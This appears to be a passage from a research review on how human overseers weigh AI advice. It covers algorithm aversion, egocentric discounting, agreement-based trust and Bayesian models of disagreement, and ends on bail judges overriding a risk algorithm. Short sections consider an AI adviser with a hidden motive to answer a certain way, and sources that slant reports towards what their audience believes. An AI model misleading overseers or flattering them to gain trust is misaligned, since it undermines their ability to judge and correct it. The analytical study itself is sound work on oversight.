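More recent reviews disagree about whether people favour humans or AI on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also concluded that this resistance depends heavily on context and is often a product of the research method. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know*, a summary of another review, reports that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but that the preference fades when they are only onlookers. That conflicts with Logg and colleagues' experiments, in which participants had to use the advice.

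A third review may explain some of the conflict. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that the review found people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to an individual's circumstances. Guessing a weight from a photograph plausibly meets both conditions. Detecting sarcasm doesn't meet the first, which fits the exception in Vodrahalli and colleagues' results.

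Two experiments from 2026 suggest that what an adviser writes can matter more than the label saying who wrote it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), ratings of expert advice changed comparatively little when the researchers labeled it as coming from a different source. People also rated expert advice above AI advice on 8 of 10 measures, including overall quality and whether they intended to rely on it. These ratings don't show whether anyone would have changed a decision.

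In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real decision about how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (by 0.92 standard deviations), but donated similar amounts on average, £25.80 after talking to the AI and £28.30 after talking to a person.

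This didn't isolate the effect of the label, because the AI gave different advice from the human advisers and wrote about eight times as many words. It also hardly tested disagreement. The AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both almost never challenged the person outright. People's high opinion of an AI that mostly agrees with them doesn't show how they would treat one that contradicts them. Nobody seems to have repeated Logg and colleagues' test with a 2026 model, using identical advice and measuring how far people revise their answers.

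### How much of the discount is specific to machines?

In Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, 34% of people turned the model down when the alternative was their own estimate, compared with 12% when the alternative was a stranger's estimate. If the 12% reflects reluctance to rely on a model at all, that reluctance would account for roughly a third of the refusals in the first group, and attachment to one's own judgment would account for the rest.

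People who revise an answer after seeing advice can discount a machine's advice less than a person's. In the group-advice version of the weight-guessing task, participants discounted both heavily. The weight they gave the advice fell short of the ideal by about 0.70 when it was labeled as human and 0.55 when it was labeled as an algorithm's. People discount machine advice more than human advice mainly on tasks they think suit humans better, and after they have seen a machine make mistakes.

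An overseer who hasn't seen the AI fail would therefore probably apply most of the discount to any adviser. Persuading them to trust the AI as much as they trust a colleague would do little good, because people also give their colleagues' advice too little weight.

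## Why does disagreement look like the adviser's mistake?

If people discount human and machine advisers alike, much of the cause must be how they compare their own judgment with someone else's. Psychologists have several rival explanations for this, which lead to different predictions. For example, if people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, hearing those reasons should make them listen more. Learning who was right should have the same effect if they discount advice because they mistake disagreement for error.

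### People know their own reasons but not the adviser's

The term "egocentric discounting" goes back to Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much people would pay for it. People discounted the advice, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they could gain one.

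Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they have better access to their own reasons than to the adviser's. An overseer who marks a sentence inaccurate remembers the web pages that led to the verdict. If the AI answers only "accurate", the overseer sees several reasons for their own verdict and none for the AI's, even if the AI has read ten times as many pages. On this account, the overseer weighs the available evidence sensibly but lacks most of the evidence on the AI's side.

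*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) cites two findings in support of this theory. People rely more on advice when they say they know little about a question, and when the task is hard. In both cases they would have fewer reasons for their own answer. But people who know little should rely more on advice under almost any theory, so these findings don't favour this one in particular.

Hütter and Ache also extended the theory. Their participants estimated the calories in 20 dishes and saw another estimate that was either close to their own or far from it. In two of the three experiments, they could then view as many more estimates as they wanted. They viewed more when the first was far from their own, and the more they viewed, the more weight they gave the advice. This suggests that people try to fill in what they don't know about the other side. But the extra estimates came without explanations,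 and a larger sample of opinions deserves more weight even if no one explains them.

Reasons do seem to change minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, and those whose belief weakened were asked what had persuaded them. Most of the 584 usable answers credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and they may credit the facts because doing so makes them look reasonable.

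Other results suggest that unequal access isn't the whole explanation. In Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, people had more confidence in their own estimate than in another participant's even before they had made their own, when they didn't yet have reasons for a particular figure. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that people kept discounting advice even when they knew how accurate the adviser was. Someone who knows that an adviser is usually right shouldn't need to hear the adviser's reasons to give the advice proper weight.

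Supplying the missing reasons also makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, as the theory predicts, whether its advice was right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate because the AI was usually right, not because they had learned to recognise its mistakes.

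### People take their own view as a plain reading of the facts

Naive realism is the belief that one sees the facts as they are, so any reasonable person with the same information would agree. On this view, someone who disagrees must be ignorant, careless or biased. Julia Minson, Varda Liberman and Lee Ross applied this idea to advice in a 2011 paper. Hütter and Ache list it among several papers that found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate.

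Naive realism makes a stronger claim than unequal access to reasons. An overseer who can't see the AI's reasons may just be unsure whether it is right, whereas a naive realist concludes that something is wrong with the AI. The theory therefore predicts that people will think less of an adviser who disagrees, even if they move towards the advice.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* found that people judged an AI's ranking less right the more it differed from their own, which fits this prediction. But anyone who believes their own answer has to think a different one less right, even if they don't think the adviser is careless or biased. The link between distance and discounting doesn't settle the question either, because it is inconsistent, and a person could sensibly doubt an extreme estimate without being a naive realist. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking people why they think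 the adviser reached a different answer, but they usually record only how much people change their answers.

### People trust advisers who agree with them

Overseers often have to judge an AI without learning the correct answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) propose that people in this position judge the adviser by their own confidence. Suppose someone choosing between two answers is 80% sure, and the adviser picks the other one. If that confidence is justified, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right, so the person should trust the adviser less in future. If the person was only 55% sure, the adviser has a 45% chance of being right and should lose much less trust.

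This is a refined form of agreement-based trust, in which people judge an adviser's reliability by how often it agrees with them. In the simplest form, they count every agreement as a success and every disagreement as a failure. Pescetelli and Yeung's version gives more weight to cases where the person was confident.

They tested the idea with a dot-counting task. Two boxes of about 200 dots appeared for 0.16 seconds, and participants chose the box with more dots and marked how sure they were. One of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers.

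In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and moved further towards their advice, and feedback made no reliable difference to either result. Among participants without feedback, the difference in trust ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference in how far they moved was significant. Agreement was a useful guide here because the more accurate advisers would agree with these participants about 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the less accurate ones.

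The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. The table shows how the advisers behaved over ten questions, of which a typical participant would get seven right.

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
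| Accurate, often disagrees | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who often agreed with them, and accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often when two were equally accurate. Even without feedback, participants moved their answers somewhat further towards the advice of accurate advisers, although this effect was borderline and smaller than the effect of agreement.

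None of the four advisers gave reasons, so unequal access to reasons can't explain these preferences. The experiment was small, with 23 people in each feedback group, and the advisers had human voices and faces. But agreement and trust are also correlated when the adviser is an AI. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment made by an AI. The more people agreed with the judgment, the more they said they would trust the system with similar ones (a correlation of 0.82).

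However, people sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas and chose which adviser they would want to ask. They most often chose the adviser that argued from the participant's values but reached the opposite decision (40% of the time), followed by the one that matched both the participant's values and decision (31%).

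But the researchers inferred people's decisions from a questionnaire about their values, so some participants may have agreed with the advice that was meant to contradict them. People can also want to hear a different view without believing it. Participants no longer preferred the adviser that disagreed when they were choosing one to consult on new tasks, to draft messages or to act for them.

### Why the rule fails when people and advisers share mistakes

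Under Pescetelli and Yeung's rule, people use their own confidence as a substitute for the correct answer. This works when they are usually right about the things they feel sure of, but it fails when they are confidently wrong and the adviser has made the same mistake.

Suppose an overseer has read an outdated web page and is 90% sure of a wrong answer. One AI has relied on the same page and agrees, so the rule gives it a 90% chance of being right. Another AI has found the correction and gives the right answer, but because it disagrees with the overseer, the rule gives it only a 10% chance. If this happens often, the overseer will come to trust the first AI more than the second, even though the second could correct their mistakes.

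The second dot experiment put participants in this position. The accurate adviser who often disagreed objected to five of every six wrong answers, while the inaccurate adviser who often agreed endorsed the same proportion. Participants were right about 69% of the time when the inaccurate adviser agreed with them and 75% when it disagreed. They should therefore have become slightly less sure of an answer when this adviser agreed with it.

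People are somewhat protected from misjudging advisers if they feel less sure when they are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung used participants' answers to simulate both rules. Counting agreements barely separated accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Weighting agreements by confidence did separate them, although agreement still had a far larger effect than accuracy. However, someone persuaded by a false source may feel as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one. If a person is equally confident about everything, weighting by confidence ranks advisers exactly as counting agreements does.

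The rule could also help explain why advisers lose their reputations so easily. If people treat confident disagreements as the adviser's errors, an adviser loses trust for correcting people as well as for making real mistakes.

### People may give more weight to advice that fits

Agreement-based trust depends on an adviser's record over many questions, but confirmation bias could affect how people weigh a single piece of advice, even from an adviser they have never met.

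*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For cases where both of an expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points, the researchers calculated how much the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate had each contributed to the second.

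| AI's figure | Weight on the AI | Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the earlier estimate (78 cases) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away (139 cases) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts favoured advice that confirmed their own flawed judgments. But how they selected cases could have produced much of the gap. They included near advice only if the AI was wrong in the same direction as the expert, so an expert who adopted it usually ended up wrong and stayed in the analysis. Far advice could be correct, and an expert who adopted correct advice ended up right and dropped out. The analysis therefore overrepresented experts who had ignored correct advice, which would lower the weight on far advice even if no expert had confirmation bias.

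A simpler measure of how much the experts followed the AI showed a smaller gap in the same cases, 0.55 for near advice and 0.49 for far advice. Rosbach and colleagues also found that when the AI's figure was further from an expert's first estimate, the expert's final answer was further from the AI's figure too. As they acknowledge, this would happen even if experts gave all advice the same weight.

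In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 members of the public diagnosed patients from short descriptions, then heard an AI's spoken recommendation with a brief explanation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. People have little reason to change an answer the AI supports, so this difference isn't evidence of bias.

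Their confidence is more suggestive. On average, it rose after the AI agreed and barely changed after the AI contradicted them, although a contradiction should make people less sure of an answer they keep. But the average includes people who switched to the AI's diagnosis and may have felt sure of it. The researchers also didn't score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people switched too rarely or too often.

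### Expert quiz players with two AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied expert overseers. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. Many of these systems were built on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from its two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The humans then gave the final answer.

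The teams used this advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Under-reliance was 3.9%, as a share of the 998 cases in which a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI had supplied the right one. Over-reliance was 1.7%, as a share of the 666 cases in which the first answer was right. (These cases add up to 1,664, although Gor and colleagues report 1,440 decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

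Under-reliance was rare partly because the teams often had no firm view to defend. In 820 of the 998 cases they were unsure or had no answer, and they then missed the correct advice only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% when they were confident. Their mistakes also depended heavily on whether an AI had backed their first answer.

| First answer | Support from the AIs | Mistake | Rate | Cases |
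|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the right answer available | One AI backs the team | Keeps the wrong answer | 64.5% | 31 |
| Wrong, with the right answer available | Neither AI backs the team | Fails to adopt the right answer | 2.0% | 967 |
| Right | At least one AI backs the team | Switches to a wrong answer | 0.5% | 604 |
| Right | Neither AI backs the team | Switches to a wrong answer | 12.9% | 62 |

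The 64.5% is 20 mistakes in 31 cases. These mistakes make up about half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments, although the 31 cases were only 3% of the opportunities for it. Confident teams kept the wrong answer in 17 of 21 such cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10. This is consistent with confident people discounting disagreement more, but the numbers are very small.

Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, but a team that had one AI agree with it and one disagree may have followed the two-to-one majority. Always keeping the first answer would also have been right in at least 85% of these cases. The published counts imply at least 183 cases in which one AI backed a right first answer and the other gave a different one, compared with 31 in which the backed answer was wrong and the other AI was right. The 64.5% is calculated only from those 31 cases, where a generally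 sensible policy failed.

People also find agreement persuasive when their own opinion isn't involved. In Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, some participants could see two separate AI assessments of a car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, participants followed the AI's overall advice more often, although that advice was right 75% of the time either way. Seeing the assessments conflict didn't change people's decisions. A preference for agreement of any kind could therefore produce some of what looks like confirmation bias.

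The tournaments also give some support to unequal access to reasons. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation referred to specific clues in the question. But Gor and colleagues didn't assign the explanations at random, and better explanations may have come with better answers. An observer attributed about 55% of the revisions where teams had a real choice to agreement between the two AIs, and only 4.4% to an explanation.

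### Do people check reasoning they agree with?

If agreement makes people less careful, they could miss flaws in an AI's reasoning as well as in its answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* didn't test this but treats it as established, based on *Critical or Compliant?*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers. In that study, they planted errors in the AI's written reasoning and asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

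Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out a crucial step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. Confident wording made them less likely to report errors but did not make them agree with the AI more.

People who agreed more with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). Park and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But participants were asked about errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may have made them disagree. The planted errors could also produce the correlation by themselves, because obvious errors led to both more reports and less agreement. To show that agreement reduces checking, researchers would have to record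 people's own verdicts first, then randomly assign them flawed reasoning for either the same verdict or the opposite one.

### Which explanations survive?

The idea that people trust advisers who agree with them has the best experimental support. Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with people while holding accuracy constant, and people put more trust in the advisers who agreed more often, even with feedback. But a record of agreement can't explain why Yaniv's students discounted guesses from randomly chosen strangers, whom they had no chance to get to know.

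People may blame the adviser for a disagreement partly because they see the reasons for their own answer but only the adviser's conclusion. This can't be the only cause, because people also favour their own judgment before they have made one. Naive realism is also a possible cause, but ordinary confidence in one's own answer could equally explain the evidence for it. The pathology experiment and the trivia tournaments are weak evidence for confirmation bias, in which people give too much weight to advice that agrees with their own view. The evidence that agreement makes people more confident is better, and includes Schultze and colleagues' experiments.

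These causes could reinforce one another. An overseer who disagrees with an AI for the first time may keep their answer because they can see only their own reasons. If they feel sure, they may count the disagreement as the AI's mistake and trust it less next time, even if it was right. When the AI makes the same error as the overseer, they become more confident and trust it more. Without outside information about who was right, the overseer would not learn from this process that they had trusted the wrong AI.

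## When is it reasonable to treat disagreement as a sign of error?

If an overseer and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the overseer is right to treat the disagreement as a sign of error. Which of them is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each is right.

Call the overseer's accuracy a and the AI's accuracy b, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

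ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

They disagree when only the AI is right, which happens at the rate b(1 − a), or when only the overseer is right, at the rate a(1 − b). When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is therefore

b(1 − a) ÷ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

This is more than one half exactly when b(1 − a) > a(1 − b). Expanding both sides gives b − ab > a − ab, which simplifies to b > a. The table shows the expected results over 100 questions for an overseer who is right 70% of the time.

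| AI's accuracy | They agree | They differ | Overseer right when they differ | AI right when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| 70% | 58 | 42 | 21 | 21 |
| 95% | 68 | 32 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Treating a disagreement as the AI's mistake is sensible in the first row. In the third it is wrong 89% of the time.

Estimates of who is more likely to be right in a disagreement should use each side's accuracy on the kind of question at hand. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the overall accuracies (75.1% for a worker, 87.7% for the AI) imply that the AI would be right in about 70% of disagreements. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers' majority verdict was more accurate than the AI, and the same formula implies that the majority would be right in about 62% of disagreements.

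An overseer's confidence in a particular answer can also justify keeping it, but only if that confidence has been reliable in the past. Someone who is right 99% of the time when they feel 99% sure can use 0.99 in the formula instead of 0.70. The 95% accurate AI then has only a 16% chance of being right when it disagrees. But if the overseer is right only 80% of the time when they feel that sure, the AI has an 83% chance of being right.

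### Why a perfect AI doesn't stand out

If an overseer is right 70% of the time, a perfect AI will agree with them only 70% of the time. An overseer who judges the AI's accuracy by how often it agrees with them would therefore rate it as 70% accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that someone who estimates accuracy this way will underestimate a good adviser unless their own judgments are always right.

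An overseer who knows their own accuracy can correct for this by solving the agreement formula for b:

b = (agreement rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

If the overseer's accuracy, a, is 70%, an agreement rate of 68% correctly implies that the AI's accuracy, b, is 95%. But an overseer who wrongly believes that their own accuracy is 95% would conclude from the same rate that the AI's is 70%. The agreement formula gives the same result if a and b are swapped, so the overseer can't tell from the agreement rate which of the two is the better judge.

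### When the overseer doesn't know how good the AI is

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know how accurate the AI is, and thinks the AI is equally likely to be 95% accurate or no better than a coin flip. The accurate AI would disagree with a 70% accurate overseer on 32% of questions, and the coin-flipping AI would disagree on 50%. After one disagreement, the probability that the AI is the accurate one falls from 0.50 to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.50), or 0.39. The overseer is right to lose some trust in the AI here, even without learning which of them was correct.

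One agreement would raise the probability only to 0.58. Disagreement lowers trust in the AI more than agreement raises it, because a good AI agrees more often than it disagrees. This may partly explain Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

In this case, the overseer should trust the AI less after the disagreement but still switch to its answer. The AI's expected accuracy beforehand was halfway between 95% and 50%, or 72.5%, which is slightly better than the overseer's. Given the disagreement, the overseer's answer has a 47% chance of being right.

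Suppose the overseer makes the same calculation but wrongly believes they are 95% accurate. They expect a good AI to disagree with them less than 10% of the time, so one disagreement lowers their estimate of the probability that the AI is good from 0.50 to 0.16. They also remain 88% sure of their own answer. Their reasoning is valid, and the only error is their estimate of their own accuracy.

More experience makes this worse. Over 25 typical questions, the 95% accurate AI would agree with the overseer 17 times and disagree 8 times. An overseer who knows that they are 70% accurate would end up 84% sure that the AI is the good one. The overconfident overseer would end up 96% sure that it is the coin-flipper, because they expected a good AI to agree about 90% of the time, and 17 agreements in 25 fit a coin-flipper better. In the long run, anyone with this overseer's record who puts their own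 accuracy above about 87% would reach the same wrong conclusion. Someone prepared to doubt themselves might notice that 68% agreement fits neither the 90% they expected from a good AI nor the 50% they expected from a coin-flipper.

### Formal models of trust in a source

Philosophers have built more general models of this reasoning. In one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and the source has a 50% chance of being reliable. If the source then asserts the claim, the listener's trust in the source should fall from 50% to 17%, while their belief in the claim should rise from 10% to 25%. People in *Annie, Are You Okay?* similarly moved towards an AI's ranking while judging it less right, and the model suggests that this combination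 isn't necessarily irrational.

An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's model as a description of how people revise their trust. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) also cites *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people reason in roughly this way about simple scenarios.

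*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) contrasts two ways to estimate a source's reliability. An outcome-based estimate compares the source's past statements with what turned out to be true. An expectation-based estimate, the kind in Bovens and Hartmann's model, is based on how well the source's statements fit what the listener already believes.

Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each received ten reports about one claim from one source. Some used expectation-based estimates, revising both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after every report. Others kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. When the listeners began with no view about the claim, the two groups ended up with almost equally accurate beliefs.

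Listeners who started out mildly trusting never detected a source that always lied, because its reports were perfectly consistent with one another. Telling listeners beforehand how often such claims were true improved their estimates of the source's reliability more than it improved their beliefs about the claims themselves. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, listeners almost ignored the reports.

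An overseer usually sees an AI answer many different questions, which gives them more evidence than ten reports about one claim. In the 25-question example, an overseer who knew their own accuracy learned that the AI was good. But to know their own accuracy, they would have needed to find out the right answers at some point.

### When the overseer and the AI share mistakes

People and AIs that rely on the same sources will often make the same mistakes, but whichever is more accurate will still be right more often when they disagree. Questions that both get right count equally towards both accuracies, so any difference in accuracy must come from questions that only one gets right. Shared mistakes do change how informative agreement and disagreement are.

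Unlike the independent AI, which is 95% accurate, a second AI is 75% accurate and shares most of the overseer's sources. Of 100 questions, it correctly answers all 70 that the overseer gets right and 5 of the 30 that the overseer gets wrong. On the other 25, it gives the same wrong answer as the overseer.

| | Independent AI, 95% accurate | AI with shared sources, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the overseer | 68 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
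| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 74% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they differ | 89% | 100% |

Suppose an overseer who is right 70% of the time has two AI advisers. The second makes five times as many mistakes as the first, but they are mostly the same mistakes the overseer makes. If the overseer judges the AIs by how often they agree with him or her, the second will look much better. Yet its agreement should barely raise the overseer's confidence above 70%, because it usually agrees even when the overseer is wrong. Its rare objections deserve more attention than the first AI's, because they occur when it has avoided a mistake it usually shares with the overseer.

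### When there are many possible answers

If a question has more than two possible answers, the overseer and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options and wrong answers are spread evenly among them. The 70% accurate overseer and the 60% accurate AI would then differ on about 57 questions in 100. The overseer would be right on 28 of these, the AI on 18 and neither on about 11. The overseer is still more likely to be right than the AI, but is right in slightly less than half of these disagreements. Some disagreements should therefore lead an overseer to reject both answers and look for another.

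Agreement between two people is stronger evidence that both are right when their mistakes are unrelated, because they will rarely choose the same wrong option. This advantage disappears if a common misconception leads them both to the same mistake.

With numerical estimates, a large disagreement can itself be a sign of error. Suppose the overseer's errors are typically about 10 units, and so are the AI's when it is working properly. There is also a one in ten chance that the AI has misread the question, in which case its errors are typically about 100 units. If the overseer knows nothing else about the true value, the best weight on the AI's estimate is about 0.49 when it is 10 units from the overseer's, 0.44 at 30 units and only 0.07 at 50. A working AI would almost never differ from the overseer by 50 units, so an estimate that far away probably comes from a misreading.

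This could justify some of the discounting of distant advice that Yaniv found among more knowledgeable students. It also means that overconfidence can do harm in another way, because people who underestimate their own errors will dismiss advice as absurd when those errors could easily explain the gap.

### When the adviser may want to mislead

An adviser with a motive to mislead deserves less trust mainly when its advice serves that motive. Suppose an AI is normally 95% accurate, but there is a 20% chance that it has a motive to answer "yes" on this question and will do so whatever the truth. If an overseer who is 70% accurate thinks the answer is "no" and the AI answers "yes", the AI has a 63% chance of being right, compared with 89% for an AI with no such motive. If the overseer thinks "yes" and the AI answers "no", the AI still has an 89% chance of being right. An overseer who became equally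 suspicious of every disagreement would therefore reject good advice.

An adviser may also have a motive to agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model readers who can't be sure how good a news source is. Like the overseer above, these readers infer that a source is better when its reports match what they already expected. News firms that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the firms. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about what really happened.

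Even when it is reasonable to distrust an adviser for disagreeing, doing so can make its advice less informative. If an adviser gains trust by agreeing, its agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right. Its objections may be more credible than usual, because it risks its reputation by making them.

### May overseers use their own reasoning against the AI?

An overseer might reason that a sentence is false and the AI marked it true, so the AI must be wrong. This sets *a* to 1 in the formula, which leaves the AI no chance of being right, however accurate it is. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is ever legitimate.

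In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence, which requires people to judge an opposing opinion without relying on the reasoning behind their own. He gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been equally reliable in the past. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither may use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, and each should now think the two figures about equally likely.

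In a variation, one friend repeatedly works out the sum on paper and with a calculator, and gets $43 every time. The other seems to have been just as careful but says $45. Many people feel that the first friend can stay confident, which seems to break the principle. Christensen replies that two careful people would so rarely get different answers that something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, drunk or only pretending to check, which the first friend can rule out more easily for themselves than for the other. This argument relies on how the first friend reached their answer, and would work equally well if that answer had been $45.

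By this standard, an overseer may doubt an AI's objection because they spent an hour checking the original records, but not because of what they concluded from them. Trick questions may be an exception. Some philosophers argue that a person who nearly fell for a trick before spotting it has good reason to think that someone of similar ability fell for it, even though the first person knows about the trick only through their own reasoning on the disputed question. An overseer who almost relied on an outdated page could likewise suspect that the AI had relied on it.

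Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give an adviser's view the same weight as their own if they considered the adviser equally reliable before the dispute. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after many disagreements that friend could conclude that they were a much better judge than the other, just by comparing two lists of guesses. Elga considers this absurd, and the agreement formula supports him because it gives the same result whichever friend is the better judge.

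Elga's rule doesn't always give both sides equal weight. Under the rule, people should judge their chance of being right as they would have in advance, had they known that this kind of disagreement would arise. The 70% accurate overseer who disagrees with the 95% accurate AI has an 11% chance of being right. The rule also lets people dismiss absurd answers. Someone who calculates their share of a modest dinner bill as $28 can dismiss a friend's answer of $280, because they would have expected in advance to be right when the other answer looked ridiculous. But if the friend found $28 equally ridiculous, and past disputes of this kind had gone either way, the person should be as unsure as in any other dispute.

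In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores the original evidence. In one of his cases, the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they both end up at 80%, and Kelly finds it implausible that comparing two mistakes could make this belief reasonable. He argues that people should consider both the evidence and the other person's opinion. Someone who has read the evidence correctly should still become less confident when an equal disagrees, but needn't always move halfway.

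Kelly also thinks Elga's argument about the races fails against his own view, because he doesn't think people should favour themselves in every disagreement. He thinks they may do so when they have in fact read the evidence better, and that over many such cases they can reasonably conclude they are the better judge.

Christensen agrees that 80% isn't a reasonable belief in Kelly's case. But he says that the principle covers only how people should respond to another person's opinion and can't repair mistakes they made beforehand. An overseer can accept this and go back to the evidence after a disagreement. But Kelly's view can't tell them whether they are the one who has read it correctly, since he accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person doing it. His view also doesn't imply that an overseer may ignore a more accurate AI, because it gives some weight even to an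 equal's opinion.

Independence does allow people to lose trust in a source that keeps disagreeing with them. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, while the rest come from a bad publisher and are 1% accurate. One owner is extremely sure that their almanac is a good one. They look up a fact, and a stranger's almanac gives a different answer. If each entry is either true or false, the owner's confidence in their almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the two almanacs also disagree on the next 16 facts, the stranger's almost certainly came from the bad publisher, and the owner can go back to trusting their own almanac on all 17.

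Just two contradictions in a row would make it about 86% likely that the stranger has the bad almanac, but only if the owner already had good reason to trust their own copy. If both people had picked their almanacs at random, 17 contradictions would show that one almanac was bad, but it would be equally likely to be either one. An overseer who disagrees with an AI 17 times in a row is in the same position unless they have a reason independent of those answers to trust their own sources.

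## Do professionals who overrule an algorithm improve on it?

Professionals who oversee an algorithm often have information that it lacks. A judge can read the details of a charge and a doctor can read a patient's history, so either may have good reason to override the algorithm's recommendation. Their overrides should make decisions more accurate if they use this information well, but less accurate if they mostly give their own opinion too much weight, as people tend to in laboratory experiments.

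### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large US city who decided which defendants to release before trial. The law required them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

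Counting the overrides that turned out badly wouldn't show whether the judges improved on the algorithm. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Also, a judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being better at predicting it.

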